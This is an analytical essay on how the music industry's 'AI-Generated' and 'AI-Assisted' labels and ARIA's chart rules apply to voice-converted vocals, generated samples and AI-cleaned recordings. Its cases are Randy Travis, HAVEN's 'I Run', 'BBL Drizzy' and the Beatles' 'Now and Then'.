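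The standards do not use the two labels' definitions. Their second condition, that a recording be "substantially human made", resembles the AI-Assisted wording, but they have no rule about lead vocals or key instruments. Houghton (2026), in *Majors and Indies Unite for Global AI Music Chart Standards*, states that AI-Generated tracks are automatically disqualified. None of the six conditions automatically disqualifies them, although most would probably fail the second. A recording of a live band behind a generated singer, for example, might pass. A Monet track would have difficulty passing, because the condition applies to the recording and the human part of the track is the words.

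Australia's ARIA uses the July definitions for its charts, and they would exclude Monet and Jacub solely because their lead vocals are AI-generated. ARIA otherwise explains "substantially human made" as meaning that human creative input is the "primary driver" of the work. Under that test, Jones could argue quite well that her poem drives everything else, but the rule about lead vocals would exclude the recording anyway.

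ARIA also dropped the condition about authorised tools for now, on the grounds that licensing is still developing. McGuirk reported that eligible music must come from legal AI services, but ARIA says in its FAQ that it has not applied this test. The test does apply to the ARIA Awards, whose entry criteria also exclude recordings with AI as the "sole or central element", according to Music Business Worldwide's *ARIA blocks AI-generated recordings from Australia’s official charts*.

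IFPI immediately applied the standards to the charts it runs, which cover 13 markets in the Middle East and North Africa, eight in Latin America, six in Southeast Asia, and South Africa. It also named 24 national charts it was working with to extend the standards, including those of France, Germany, Italy, South Korea, Sweden and Australia. Australia's new rules took effect with the chart dated 31 August. The main British and American charts were on neither list, so the standards gave Billboard no new reason to exclude Monet.

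### When a label also decides eligibility

A label that only informs listeners does an honest artist fairly little harm, because only some people will skip the track. Admitting the same facts harms the artist much more if they also decide who can chart. In Australia an ineligible recording can lose its chart position, its gold or platinum accreditation and any No. 1 award, and it cannot compete for an ARIA Award. Complete Music Update remarked that the sixth condition makes the labelling scheme "somewhat less voluntary" for anyone who hopes to chart.

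Suppose Stellar released another Jacub song in Australia. If it declared that the voice was AI-generated, the song would be excluded from the charts. If it claimed that the song was AI-Assisted, the song might chart. Stellar has already described its AI tools as "assisting instruments", and many people would understand "AI-Assisted" that way. Stellar could also say nothing and hope that nobody investigated. Either dishonest option would leave listeners less informed than a label with no consequences would.

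The black AI-Generated label was always going to discourage some artists from disclosing their use of AI, but the condition about authorised tools also gives artists who qualify for the white AI-Assisted label a reason to keep quiet. Where a chart applies that condition, a singer who discloses a generated choir may be asked which generator she used. If it was unlicensed, she could lose a chart place that she would have kept by saying nothing.

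But chart eligibility gives the makers of most generated tracks no reason to lie, because those tracks will never come near a chart. The tracks that do chart attract attention, as Stellar found out. Software can also detect a generated voice, and ARIA can correct past charts if it later discovers the lie. A record company with many artists would take a considerable risk by lying for the sake of one hit.

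The greater danger is probably in doubtful cases, where nobody has to lie. The person who decides whether a generated drum part is "key" may now gain or lose a chart place depending on the answer. Over time, this could push many borderline recordings towards AI-Assisted, and listeners would learn less from the difference between the two tiles.

ARIA has kept the two systems partly separate. Artists answer a question about generative AI when they submit a release for the chart, and ARIA says that the accuracy of this answer is what matters. But its Code of Practice, published in August (ARIA, 2026), also allows it to exclude recordings that do not comply with "any industry or legally required AI labelling standards". Because the labelling standard is voluntary, it is unclear whether an artist who answers ARIA truthfully but leaves the label off Spotify would be in breach.

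The music lawyer Chris Castle takes a more favourable view of combining the labels with the chart standards. Houghton reports that Castle considers them together the beginnings of a system for governing AI in recorded music, and thinks reliable data could also improve royalty payments and licensing. He is right that the same information would be useful to many people, but each new use also gives someone another reason to misreport it.

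ARIA treats a version that replaces the generated parts with human performances as a new recording. If Jones hired a singer and musicians to record "How Was I Supposed to Know?", that version could therefore enter the Australian chart on its own merits, but the Suno version's chart history would not carry over.

### The Copyright Office's question

US copyright requires a human author. In January 2025 the US Copyright Office published *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2: Copyrightability*, on which parts of a work made with AI someone can own under that rule. The report does not define where assistance ends and generation begins. Its conclusions are more favorable to Jones than the label is.

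The Office concluded that prompts alone do not currently give a user enough control over the result to make that person its author. Rewriting a prompt many times doesn't change this, because each attempt produces another result the user doesn't control. But if someone puts their own work into a generator and people can still perceive it in the output, they remain the author of that part. For example, the Office registered a picture that an artist made by feeding a drawing into an image generator, but the registration covered only the human drawing still visible in the picture. A person can also be the author of a creative selection, arrangement or modification of generated material.

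Listeners can hear Jones's poems in the recording, so, as with the drawing, she should own the copyright in her words no matter who or what sings them. Suno generated the melody, voice and accompaniment from a description, and these probably have no author. Copyright would let Jones stop a rival from singing her words, but might not let her stop the rival from copying the instrumental introduction.

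The table shows how both tests apply to a few kinds of recording. The copyright column is an interpretation of the Office's general conclusions, which the Office applies case by case.

| Recording | July label it would fall under | What US copyright would probably protect |
|---|---|---|
| Human words, with generated music and singing | AI-Generated | The words |
| An entirely generated song that humans perform | None | The recorded performance |
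| The best parts of many generated versions, which a person edits together | AI-Generated | Perhaps the selection and arrangement |
| A human song with a human singer and band, and a generated choir | AI-Assisted | Everything except the choir |

In the first two rows, the label matches the copyright status of the recording but not that of the song. In the third, editing can earn someone a limited copyright but doesn't change the label. The Copyright Office requires applicants to disclose any AI-generated material that is more than trivial. It then registers the human parts of a work and excludes the rest, whereas a track-level label applies one category to the whole recording.

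Jones can therefore own her lyrics and still have to accept the black tile. The distinction matters more to a company buying rights in Monet's songs than to a listener, because the lyrics may be the only part of the songs that copyright clearly protects.

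## A human performance changed into another voice

Telisha Jones writes words that software sings, whereas in voice conversion a person sings the lead vocal and software then replaces the sound of their voice with another. The team behind Randy Travis's "Where That Came From" (2024) worked this way, and the producers of HAVEN's "I Run" (2025) say they did too. The July definitions do not settle which label either recording would get. AI-Assisted is possible if the label depends on the human performance, but the label would be AI-Generated if it depends on the voice people hear. Neither label would show whether the person whose voice the software imitated had consented.

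### How voice conversion works

Suppose Anna sings a line and a producer wants listeners to hear it in Ben's voice. Someone first has to train a model on recordings of Ben singing unaccompanied, or on his finished songs with the instruments removed by stem separation. The model learns how Ben sounds on different vowels and consonants, on high and low notes, and when he sings quietly or loudly.

The software then analyses Anna's recording in slices of perhaps a hundredth of a second. For each slice, it estimates the speech sound, pitch and loudness, and discards as much as it can of what makes the voice recognisably hers. If Ben's voice is lower, the producer may move the melody down, often by an octave. Finally, the model produces new audio with the same speech sounds at the same points in the tune, in Ben's voice.

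Voice conversion keeps Anna's words, melody and phrasing, including where she breathes, slides up to a note or comes in late. It changes the timbre, the quality that lets people tell two singers apart when both hold the same note. Pitch correction does roughly the opposite, changing the notes but keeping the singer's voice.

However, people recognise singers by more than timbre. If Ben always sings behind the beat and Anna doesn't, the converted recording will have Ben's tone but Anna's timing. Vibrato, the regular wobble on a long note, is largely a change in pitch, so it also tends to come from Anna.

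### "Where That Came From"

Travis, an American country singer, had a stroke in 2013 that left him with aphasia, which limits his speech. He released no new music for more than a decade. According to Warner Music Nashville, executives at his record company were discussing what a good use of AI would be in early 2023, and Cris Lacy, who helps run the company's Nashville division, suggested giving Travis his voice back. Warner Music Nashville also says that Travis and his longtime producer, Kyle Lehning, were excited by the idea. But according to American Songwriter's *How Randy Travis and His Team Used AI*, Lehning was skeptical at first and thought AI copies of voices sounded like "a parlor trick".

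ABC News' *With help from AI, Randy Travis got his voice back* reports that developers in London built two models of Travis's voice, one from 12 vocal stems and the other from 42. The 42 stems came from recordings made between 1985 and 2013, before his stroke.

James Dupré, another country singer, provided the vocal. Accounts differ on when he recorded it. Holler says the label brought him in as a "surrogate" voice for the project, but American Songwriter's *Who Is James Dupré* says he recorded the song with Lehning around 2011 and that nobody released it. The earlier date is more credible because Warner also describes an unreleased Dupré recording, and Dupré said he had at first assumed that Travis recorded the song years ago.

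Lehning put Dupré's vocal through the models, which took about five minutes. He told the Associated Press that the result was already "70, 75%" of what people hear on the finished record, though this is his own rough estimate. He and the engineer Casey Wood then chose the best passages from the two models, altered the speed of the vibrato, and slowed and relaxed some phrases, because Travis is a laid-back singer. Conversion would be expected to carry over Dupré's vibrato and phrasing. Warner says the editing took months and that Travis was involved throughout.

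The lead vocal released on 3 May 2024 is built on Dupré's performance, with a timbre learned from Travis's old recordings and phrasing that Lehning and Wood adjusted by hand. The headline of Everything Nash's article *Randy Travis Uses AI to Release ‘Where That Came From’* includes the words "It's Still His Vocal". That reasonably describes the sound, although Travis did not sing this song.

### The two versions of "I Run"

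HAVEN is the project of the British producer Harrison Walker, who made the dance track "I Run" with Jacob Donaghue, known as Waypoint. The track has a smooth, soulful female voice. Walker says he sang the vocal himself and then used Suno to transform it, and Donaghue said AI gave "our original vocal a female tone", according to Savage's *Jorja Smith's record label hits out at 'AI clone' song*. They showed videos of their original computer files to Billboard.

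This may not have been voice conversion in the strict sense, because Walker said he had prompted Suno for "soulful vocal samples". Suno can generate melodies and phrasing as well as voices, so it may have followed Walker's singing closely or used it only as a rough guide. His original take seems to be unpublished, so outsiders can't compare it with Suno's version. If Suno invented the melody or the phrasing, there is little case for the AI-Assisted label.

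Many listeners thought they were hearing the British singer Jorja Smith. The Fader's *HAVEN. vs. Jorja Smith* (2025) reports that she replied "it's not meeeee" under a video. Walker and Donaghue deny naming her in their prompts, and it is not known whether Suno was trained on her recordings. Complete Music Update's *Creators are collateral damage in AI race says Jorja Smith’s label* says the resemblance could have been deliberate, a result of how Suno responds to words like "soulful", or a coincidence. It also cites a Guardian report that many of HAVEN's posts promoting the track carried the tag #jorjasmith, which would have encouraged people to believe the voice was hers even if the resemblance was accidental.

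In a statement covered by Music Business Worldwide's *Jorja Smith’s label FAMM seeks share of royalties from viral track*, Smith's record label, FAMM, accused HAVEN's team of relying on public confusion and of sending the track through four distributors to get around takedowns. FAMM also said that once the song went viral, the team asked whether Smith would sing on a remix.

The track had reached No. 11 on Spotify's US chart when streaming services removed it in mid-November 2025. The RIAA, IFPI and The Orchard, which distributes FAMM's music, had sent takedown notices alleging copyright infringement and the "misrepresentation" of another artist, according to a report quoted in Slashdot's *Viral Song Created with Suno's genAI Removed From Streaming Platforms*. Spotify said it prohibits artist impersonation and had paid no royalties for the streams. Beck's *The music industry is getting used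 to AI* reports that Broke Records, one of the companies behind the release, tried to have the track restored and maintained that HAVEN owned the copyright.

In Britain the song spent one week at No. 56 and was at No. 9 in the next midweek update, according to Official Charts' *I RUN*. The Official Charts Company then suspended it. In a statement reproduced in Songfacts' *I Run*, the company cited the takedown notices and its policy of excluding music it believes may infringe someone's rights.

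Songfacts says that Billboard excluded the song because it was AI-generated. But Complex's *HAVEN.'s Viral Track "I Run" Embroiled in Charts Controversy Over AI Speculation* reports that Billboard explained the exclusion by saying it can withhold titles involved in active legal disputes over copyright. Neither chart company had to decide whether a converted vocal counts as human, so their decisions don't show how the July labels apply to one.

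HAVEN soon released a new version with the singer Kaitlin Aragon. It also reached No. 9 and stayed in the UK top 100 for 24 weeks, according to Official Charts' *Chart history of I RUN*. The new version would need no label if Walker and Donaghue used no generative AI in the rest of the recording. FAMM claims that both versions infringe Smith's rights, and it wants a share of the song if it can establish that AI helped to write the melody and lyrics.

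### Who performed the lead vocal?

The case for AI-Assisted begins with the last sentence of its definition, which requires that humans "performed the lead vocal", as Dupré and, by his own account, Walker did. The wording doesn't require the performer to be the artist named on the record, or the performer's own voice to remain audible. The first example under AI-Generated also supports the AI-Assisted label, because it refers to a lead vocal "performance" that AI generated. In a faithful conversion, a person decided how to sing each line, and AI changed the timbre. That change could be one of the "expressive elements" that AI-Assisted allows.

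On the other reading, AI generated the lead vocal performance, and a human recording only guided it. This reading relies on the words "generated" and "creative elements of the recording". The model produced the lead vocal that people hear, and Dupré's voice is not in it. The labels apply to recordings, where a singer's tone can matter as much as the tune. Few people would have cared about this recording of "Where That Came From" if it had kept Dupré's timbre.

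The table assumes that humans made the rest of each recording and that Suno kept Walker's phrasing.

| Recording | Who sang | Voice people hear | Label if the singing decides | Label if the voice decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Where That Came From" | James Dupré | A model of Randy Travis's | AI-Assisted | AI-Generated |
| "I Run", original | Harrison Walker | A female voice from Suno | AI-Assisted | AI-Generated |
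| "I Run", new version | Kaitlin Aragon | Her own | None | None |

A faithful conversion fits the wording of AI-Assisted slightly better, because "performed" and "performance" naturally refer to what a singer does. But that label could mislead people, since a Travis fan told that AI-Assisted means a human performed the lead vocal would naturally assume the human was Travis.

Applied strictly, each reading also leads to an odd result. Suppose a singer with a cold records a song, and her producer converts the vocal using a model of her healthy voice. One reading would label the recording AI-Generated, which would be harsh because she sang the song and the voice is hers. Now suppose a producer mumbles a tune into a phone, and software corrects the notes and timing and replaces the voice. The other reading would label this AI-Assisted, although mumbling a tune barely counts as performing a lead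 vocal.

SAG-AFTRA's *Artificial Intelligence Agreement*, part of the union's terms with record companies, defines a "Digital Voice Replica" as something a company can use "in lieu of the Artist actually performing". That supports the common-sense view that Travis did not perform "Where That Came From", but it doesn't settle whether Dupré did. The agreement also excludes digital manipulation of an artist's actual voice from its definition of "Synthetic Voice", which is closer to Walker's position. Both definitions exist to determine who must consent or be paid, so they are weak evidence of what the labels mean.

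IFPI and its partners could settle this by adding one sentence. They could define a lead vocal as AI-generated whenever AI produced the voice people hear, even if someone sang it first. Or they could define it as human if AI changed only the timbre and kept a person's melody, timing and phrasing. The second rule gives singers more credit but is harder to apply, because someone would have to judge how much of the original performance survived. That would be difficult for "I Run". Either rule could include an exception for singers who convert their own voices.

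The choice matters most in Australia, where ARIA uses the definitions to decide which recordings can chart. The original "I Run" reached the Australian top 10 in 2025, before those rules existed. It would now be ineligible if its classification depends on the altered voice, but could qualify if the human singing is what counts.

The SAG-AFTRA agreement lists older tools that can also alter a voice's pitch and timbre, including Little AlterBoy, a studio effect that can make a man sound more like a woman. If Walker had used that effect instead of Suno, his recording would need no label, although listeners would still have heard an altered version of his voice.

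### Consent and whose voice it is

Travis agreed to the use of his voice and worked on the recording, whereas Smith gave no permission and her record company objected. Both recordings would still get the same label on either reading, because the definitions depend on how much AI contributed, not on whether anyone gave permission. A stranger could train a model on Travis's old records without asking him, convert Dupré's vocal in the same way, and correctly apply the same label as Warner.

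The labels also do not identify the imitated singer. Listeners can tell from Travis's name on the release whose voice they are hearing, but not that Dupré sang the song. They cannot tell from HAVEN's name whose voice Walker started with or whose voice the result resembles.

Dupré's position shows that consent can involve two people. He told Rolling Stone that he was "fascinated" when he heard about the AI, and there is no sign that he objected, but his remarks suggest that he learned of the conversion only after it had happened. SAG-AFTRA's rule on replicas requires consent from the artist whose voice a company copies, here Travis, but does not separately require consent from the singer whose performance is converted. Mary Travis, Randy's wife, said she hoped the project would set a standard for giving credit where it is due. A credit such as "performed by James Dupré, with Randy Travis's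 voice used by permission" would meet that standard better than either tile.

The permissions needed also depend on the use. Complete Music Update explains that training a model on a singer's records involves copyright in the songs and recordings, while imitating the singer involves separate rights in the voice. These voice rights vary by country. Britain has no general personality right, although a singer there may be able to sue someone who misleads the public into thinking that a record is hers. Venable argues that a mastering assistant and a clone of a living performer's voice should not be in the same legal category, because they require different permissions.

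There are good reasons to leave consent out of the labels, which have to be simple enough to understand at a glance. A "with permission" mark would often rest on the word of the person who released the track, and Walker could have said sincerely that he had nobody to ask, because he denies imitating Smith. The takedown notices also worked in 2025 without any label. If Walker had labeled the track AI-Assisted from the start, the RIAA and IFPI would have had the same complaint about impersonation. FAMM itself called for both clear labels on AI material and payment to artists whose work trains the models.

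SAG-AFTRA supports the labels on similar terms. In IMPALA's edition of the joint announcement, its chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, called transparency "only the beginning".

The union also wants consent and fair pay, and its agreement sets terms for both. Before a company releases a recording with a replica of an artist's voice, it must get consent in a separate document that includes a reasonably specific description of the intended use. New consent normally covers one project, which can be a whole album. If an artist dies without giving consent, the company must try to get it from whoever represents the artist's rights.

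Artists who earn royalties are paid for a replica under their own contracts. Session singers, who usually receive a fee instead, get at least three "sides" per project for a replica, according to SAG-AFTRA's *Contract Bulletin A.I. for Sound Recordings* (2025). A side is the union's unit of pay for recording work. An artist who disputes the consent can ask the company to stop distributing the track. If the company promptly makes a good-faith effort to do so, the artist can take no further action under the agreement.

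These terms fit Travis's recording much better than "I Run". A replica must be made exclusively from recordings of the artist it copies and must be intended to recreate that artist. The voice on "I Run" came from a general music generator, and Walker denies intending to copy Smith. The voice doesn't fit the definition of a synthetic voice either, because listeners recognised it as a real singer's and it began with Walker's own singing. Even if the agreement had applied to HAVEN's record companies, Smith would have had difficulty using it to demand consent or payment.

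## A generated sample in a human recording

"Where That Came From" and "I Run" are hard to label because it is unclear whether a human performed the lead vocal. On "U My Everything" (2024), the rappers Sexyy Red and Drake clearly performed the lead vocals, but the music behind part of Drake's verse samples "BBL Drizzy", a soul song generated by software. "U My Everything" would probably fall under AI-Assisted, but the July wording doesn't define how prominent a generated sample can be before the label changes to AI-Generated. AI-Assisted also covers so many kinds of recording that a listener would learn little about this one from the label alone.

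### Sampling

Sampling means copying a piece of an existing recording and using it in a new one. New Feeling's *What Does Sampling Mean in An Era of Instant Music Generation?* describes it as listening, searching, cutting and arranging. A hip-hop producer might search old soul records for four good bars, then speed them up, repeat them and add drums to make a beat, the backing track that a rapper performs over.

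A sample copies both a recording and the composition in it, so the producer normally needs permission from the owners of each, who can refuse. Getting permission can be complicated and costly, according to The Ringer (2023), and whoever made the new song also has to give up part of the publishing, which is the songwriters' side of the income.

With a music generator, the producer can instead type "1970s soul ballad, pleading male voice" and sample the result. Young Guru, Jay-Z's longtime engineer, estimates that "more than half" of sample-based hip-hop tracks now use retro samples made this way, according to The Decoder's *Insiders liken AI to the Ozempic of the music industry*. His estimate is an impression rather than a count, but if it is even roughly right, the labels will have to cover generated samples much more often than a famous singer's converted voice.

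In a Billboard report that Radio X republished, the publishing executive Evan Bogart thought AI could replace obscure samples that producers cut up beyond recognition, but doubted it could replace samples people enjoy because they remember the old song.

### From a joke to a Drake verse

In April 2024 the rapper Rick Ross joked that Drake had gotten a Brazilian butt lift, a kind of cosmetic surgery, and "BBL Drizzy" began trending on Twitter. Willonius Hatcher, a comedian known as King Willonius, wrote lyrics about it and put them into Udio. The software generated the singing, melody and instruments, according to Flip the Media's *Did Metro Boomin create BBL Drizzy*. Hatcher has complained that people think AI wrote the lyrics too.

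Hatcher told HOT 97, in *‘BBL Drizzy’ Creator King Willonius On AI & Black Music*, that the whole process took 10 or 15 minutes. In MusicRadar's *People think you just press a button and make a hit song*, he described a more laborious process, with a lot of trial and error and repeated extensions of the generated song. Both accounts could be true, since generators work quickly. According to HYFIN's *The Story Behind King Willonius and His AI Hit BBL Drizzy* (2024), he made many versions, from gospel to Afrobeat, and the second went viral. Udio has confirmed from its own data that Hatcher made the song on its platform, which is useful because someone else claimed the song and Spotify took it down.

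On 5 May the producer Metro Boomin, whom Drake had insulted in a song, released a beat built on a sped-up version of Hatcher's track, according to Vulture's *Metro Boomin Couldn't Have Made 'BBL Drizzy' Without This Comedian*. He offered $10,000 and a free beat to whoever rapped over it best. Flip the Media reports that he didn't know the singer was artificial. He never formally released the beat. His lawyer, Uwonda Carter, said his record company thought the sample would need clearing first, and nobody knew what that meant for an AI song.

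"U My Everything" followed on 24 May. Sexyy Red had improvised her part in the studio and wanted the rapper Chief Keef as her guest, according to 99 Jamz's *Sexyy Red reveals "U My Everything" with Drake was supposed to be*. Chief Keef got stuck on his verse, and she eventually sent the song to Drake. Midway through Drake's verse, the music switches to "BBL Drizzy", a tune made to mock him, and he raps over it.

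Accounts differ on which version he used. REVOLT's *Drake rapped over the BBL Drizzy beat and Twitter has thoughts* identifies it as Metro Boomin's instrumental. Carter said that only Hatcher's original needed clearing if the song used nothing else, and that Metro Boomin wanted no share. The three credited producers are Tay Keith, Luh Ron and Jake Fridkis. Which version he used affects who deserves a production credit but hardly affects the label, because the same generated singer is on both.

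The table assumes that nobody used generative AI for anything else. The third row describes a typical entry in Metro Boomin's contest.

| Recording | What people made | What Udio generated | Label it would fall under |
|---|---|---|---|
| "BBL Drizzy", King Willonius | The lyrics | The singing, melody and instruments | AI-Generated |
| Metro Boomin's beat | The lyrics and the production | The sampled singing and music | AI-Generated, most likely |
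| A rap over the whole beat | The lead vocal, all the words and the production | The same sample, throughout | AI-Generated, if the sample is "key" |
| "U My Everything" | Both lead vocals and most of the music | The sample in part of Drake's verse | AI-Assisted, if the sample is not "key" |

### Paying for the human part

Hatcher's lawyer, Donald Woodard, treated the recording of "BBL Drizzy" as public domain, free for anyone to use, because Udio had made it. But Hatcher had written the words, so he was owed money as a songwriter. The two sides agreed terms on 28 May, four days after "U My Everything" came out. *AI-generated 'BBL Drizzy' started as a Drake joke* (Roytburg, 2024) reports that Hatcher received a cash advance and a portion of the publishing profits.

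The payment therefore depended on the human part of the sample, whereas the July label would depend on the generated part. Neither a songwriting credit for Hatcher nor an AI-Assisted label would by itself show both that a comedian wrote the words and that software sang them.

The deal also shows why producers might want more generated samples, which Woodard and Carter expect to be cheaper and simpler to clear. Carter thinks loop producers, who make short musical phrases for other producers, have the most to fear. They can receive 5% to 10% or more of the producer's side of the publishing. If a generated phrase has no human author, the producer may not owe anyone that share.

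### When a sample becomes a key performance

Hatcher's original is easy to classify because its lead vocal is generated. His lyrics don't affect its label, just as Telisha Jones's lyrics don't affect the label on a Xania Monet track.

Metro Boomin's beat is harder to classify. The generated singer is the main voice on it, so the simplest reading is that this is the lead vocal and the beat would be AI-Generated. One could object that a beat is unfinished until somebody raps over it, and that producers treat a sampled voice more like an instrument. That would be a reasonable description of how hip-hop works, but it would do little to change the classification, because the sample would still be the most prominent instrument on the record. Speeding it up was a human decision, but the voice is still generated.

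A contest entry adds a human lead vocal, so its label depends only on whether the sample is a key instrumental performance. It probably is, because it carries the tune from beginning to end. If so, the entry would carry a black tile marked "AI", which would have surprised most of the people who rapped over the beat.

The announcement gives no example of a prominent voice that isn't the lead. The "BBL Drizzy" sample includes a generated band, so it can count as instrumental. But a song could have a rapper on three verses and an unaccompanied generated singer on the chorus. The rapper would perform much more of the song, but listeners may remember the chorus best. Someone would have to decide whether a song can have two lead vocals and, if so, whether one generated lead is enough for the "AI-Generated" label.

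AI-Assisted is the better fit for "U My Everything", though the case is fairly close. Both rappers are human, and the sample arrives partway through one verse. Sexyy Red had recorded the song before Drake joined it, which suggests that it didn't depend on a joke about him. The word "key" describes an "instrumental performance", so it more naturally refers to what a part does in the music than to how much attention it attracts. The best argument for AI-Generated relies on the second reading, under which the sample would easily qualify because it is the reason people talked about the track at all.

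Length does not easily settle such cases, because a sample has at least two lengths. If a producer generates a two-second phrase and repeats it without a break through a three-minute song, AI made two seconds of audio, or about 1% of the running time, but the phrase plays 90 times and is present for 100% of the song. Under a limit of, say, 20%, the song could receive either label, depending on which length the producer reported.

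Volume is also a poor measure of how much a generated sample matters to a recording. A generated cymbal crash may be the loudest sound on a record without mattering much, while a whole song can depend on a quiet bass line. *Songwriting 2.0* gives a generated bass riff as an example of how ambiguous "partial" AI use becomes when a songwriter samples a fully generated work.

ARIA's chart guidance uses both length and loudness, treating short AI samples in the background as negligible. This works reasonably well for brief, faint sounds, which are unlikely to be central to a song, but a long or loud sample isn't necessarily key.

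A more useful test would be to mute the sample and listen to what remains. Without it, Metro Boomin's beat would lose its tune and its joke, while "U My Everything" would lose a surprise in one verse. The test still requires judgement, and it can fail when a recording has several generated parts. A song might still work without its generated strings, or without its generated keyboards, but have almost no music left without both. The producer would have to mute all the generated parts together and ask whether AI had made "the primary portion" of the recording.

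Muting also doesn't help when a producer cuts a generated soul record into tiny pieces and plays them on a keyboard in a new order. The producer creates the tune and timing from AI-generated sounds. ARIA disregards AI instrument sounds that a person then plays, and a similar rule would make sense here if little of the original performance survived. By contrast, the singer on "BBL Drizzy" is still easy to recognise on Metro Boomin's beat.

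The result matters more in Australia, where AI-Generated tracks can't chart. McGuirk also quotes an ARIA requirement that humans "wrote the song". People wrote all the words of "U My Everything", but Udio generated the tune of the sample. If a similar song were released there now, it might be unclear whether it met that requirement, even if everyone agreed that it was AI-Assisted.

A producer can also get the label wrong in good faith. If the July scheme had existed in 2024, Metro Boomin could have released his beat without a label because he thought he was sampling a human singer. Anyone who then used his beat would have repeated the mistake.

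### What AI-Assisted leaves out

Suppose a singer and her guitarist record a song and generate a ten-second backing vocal for the last chorus. Another singer and guitarist generate a string section, a choir and all the percussion, which play throughout their song. If the guitar and lead vocal are the key performances in both songs, both recordings would get the white tile, as would "U My Everything".

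To a listener, these recordings have little in common. Someone who doesn't mind a generated harmony may care a lot that no orchestra played the strings. The white tile wouldn't show that the strings were generated, or distinguish ten seconds of generated audio from three minutes.

The main argument for one broad category is that people have to be able to use it. In the joint announcement, the heads of IFPI and the RIAA call the labels "immediately understandable and easily scalable". A phone screen has room for a small icon beside a song title, but not for a list of every part in the arrangement. More categories would also require more decisions: with separate labels for light and heavy assistance, someone would have to decide whether the choir made the assistance heavy, as well as whether the drums were key.

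A broad category can also protect people who use a little AI. Labeling the song with one generated harmony "AI vocals" would be accurate, but many listeners would conclude that the singer was fake. "AI-Assisted" at least implies that she was real. According to Music Business Worldwide, Mitch Glazier of the RIAA told the Wall Street Journal that artists who want to use AI should be able to, and that transparency is the best way to "have it both ways". A mild label that doesn't expose every small decision fits that aim.

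However, the protection is incomplete. The singer with one generated harmony gets the same label as people who generated most of their arrangements, and if listeners think less of a track because of an AI label, hers suffers as much as theirs. She may reasonably decide to record the harmony again with a friend, or not to disclose that it was generated.

Venable objected to putting a mastering assistant and a voice clone in one category. The same objection applies within the white tile, because a generated harmony and a generated orchestra raise different questions about whose work the software replaced.

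Naming the parts would also make disclosure easier in one respect, because a producer knows whether AI generated the strings and could say so without deciding whether strings are "primary". Fans could then decide for themselves how much it matters. The Digital Media Association, which represents streaming companies, has asked for fuller and more reliable AI data to come with recordings.

This is the stronger argument, partly because services could keep the simple icons. A service could show the white tile beside the title and name the generated parts in the credits, as some have begun to do. The labels' backers seem to accept that the tiles are only a start. IFPI and the RIAA expect to offer "additional information" as more services adopt the labels and the technology changes, but they have not said what it would be or when it would come. Helen Smith of IMPALA called the scheme an "important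 initial step".

It would be better to collect the details now, even if services don't display them yet. If artists only choose between two labels, there will be no record of which parts were generated, and three years later a producer may not remember whether a tambourine part was one of them. Samples would need their own entry. "AI vocals" in the credits of "U My Everything" would suggest that software had imitated Drake or Sexyy Red, while "AI-generated soul sample" would be accurate and would avoid arguments over whether the sample is key.

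## An old recording cleaned with machine learning

The Beatles' "Now and Then" (2023) needed AI only to extract John Lennon's voice from an old home tape. People performed every part on the record, whereas part of "U My Everything" features a singer who never existed. "Now and Then" would probably need neither label, because AI-Assisted requires generative AI to have made an expressive element. The exact threshold for that label is less clear, partly because some tools for cleaning up recordings now generate sound too.

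### Getting Lennon's voice off the tape

Lennon recorded the song in the late 1970s, singing at the piano in his New York apartment. Co-producer Giles Martin said in Michigan Public's *How producers used AI to finish The Beatles' 'last' song* (2023) that a television was on in the background, and the tape had a loud electrical hum. Yoko Ono gave it to the other three Beatles in 1994. They recorded some parts the next year, then gave up. According to Abbey Road's *The Beatles announce last-ever song Now and Then* (2023), nobody could then separate the voice from the piano well enough, and George Harrison thought the technical problems were insurmountable.

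The solution came from Peter Jackson's documentary *Get Back*, whose original sound was mostly recorded with a single microphone. New Scientist's *Beatles Documentary Get Back Used Custom AI to Strip Unwanted Sound* (2021) reports that Jackson's team found no published method good enough. They consulted the computer scientist Paris Smaragdis and built their own neural network, called MAL, using better training recordings than academics had. Jackson told Variety, as quoted by MusicRadar, that they taught MAL what a guitar, a bass and a voice sound like, then what Lennon and Paul McCartney sound like.

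MusicRadar's *How AI helped us hear the "final" Beatles song* calls the method time-frequency masking. The software divides the recording into short time slices and each slice into narrow frequency bands, which gives a grid of cells. For each cell, the network estimates how much of the sound is voice. If a cell has a loudness of 10 and the network estimates that 70% of it is Lennon's voice, 7 goes to the vocal track and 3 to everything else. The software then turns the vocal grid back into audio.

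A mask can only keep or reduce what is already on the tape. If the piano had completely drowned out a word, masking would have produced a damaged word or some leftover piano, but not a new word.

Martin described a way to check the result. The engineers put the separated parts back together, turn the combined sound wave upside down, and play it against the original. The two should cancel out and leave silence. Silence is good evidence that the software added nothing overall, but it doesn't show that the parts were separated correctly, because a piano note left in the vocal by mistake would also cancel out.

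### What people added

McCartney and Ringo Starr finished the song in 2022. Starr recorded new drums. McCartney played bass, guitar, a piano part that matches Lennon's, and a slide guitar solo inspired by Harrison, who had died in 2001. Harrison's own guitar parts came from the 1995 sessions. Musicians in Los Angeles recorded a string arrangement, and Martin and McCartney added backing vocals from three Beatles recordings of the 1960s.

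In June 2023 McCartney told the BBC that AI had helped to extract Lennon's voice. He later clarified that nothing had been "artificially or synthetically created" and that they had cleaned up existing recordings. Martin was more ambivalent about the technology. Discussing MAL's later work on the *Anthology* series, he said "God bless AI, and it's good and bad", according to MusicRadar.

If McCartney's account is right, nobody used generative AI in the recording, so it needs no label under the July definitions. McCartney imitated Harrison's guitar style and Lennon's piano playing, but he played the parts himself. MAL learned what Lennon sounds like, much as the models behind "Where That Came From" learned Randy Travis's voice. But those models produced singing that Travis never did, whereas MAL only separated Lennon's singing from the other sounds on an old recording.

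### The Grammy and the human authorship rule

"Now and Then" won the Grammy for Best Rock Performance in 2025 and was a nominee for Record of the Year. The Recording Academy's *69th GRAMMY Awards Rules & Guidelines* (2026), which govern the 2027 awards, allow works with AI material on these conditions:

- only human creators can be nominees or winners;
- the human authorship must be "meaningful and more than de minimis", which the rules define as "so minor as to merit disregard";
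- that authorship must be relevant to the category, so a performance award requires a meaningful human performance and a songwriting award requires meaningful human work on the music or lyrics;
- whoever is responsible for AI material cannot win for that part of the work.

"Now and Then" would easily meet the authorship conditions. According to MyJoyOnline, the Academy's Harvey Mason jr. told Variety that the aim was to avoid giving an award to a computer or to "someone who just prompted AI".

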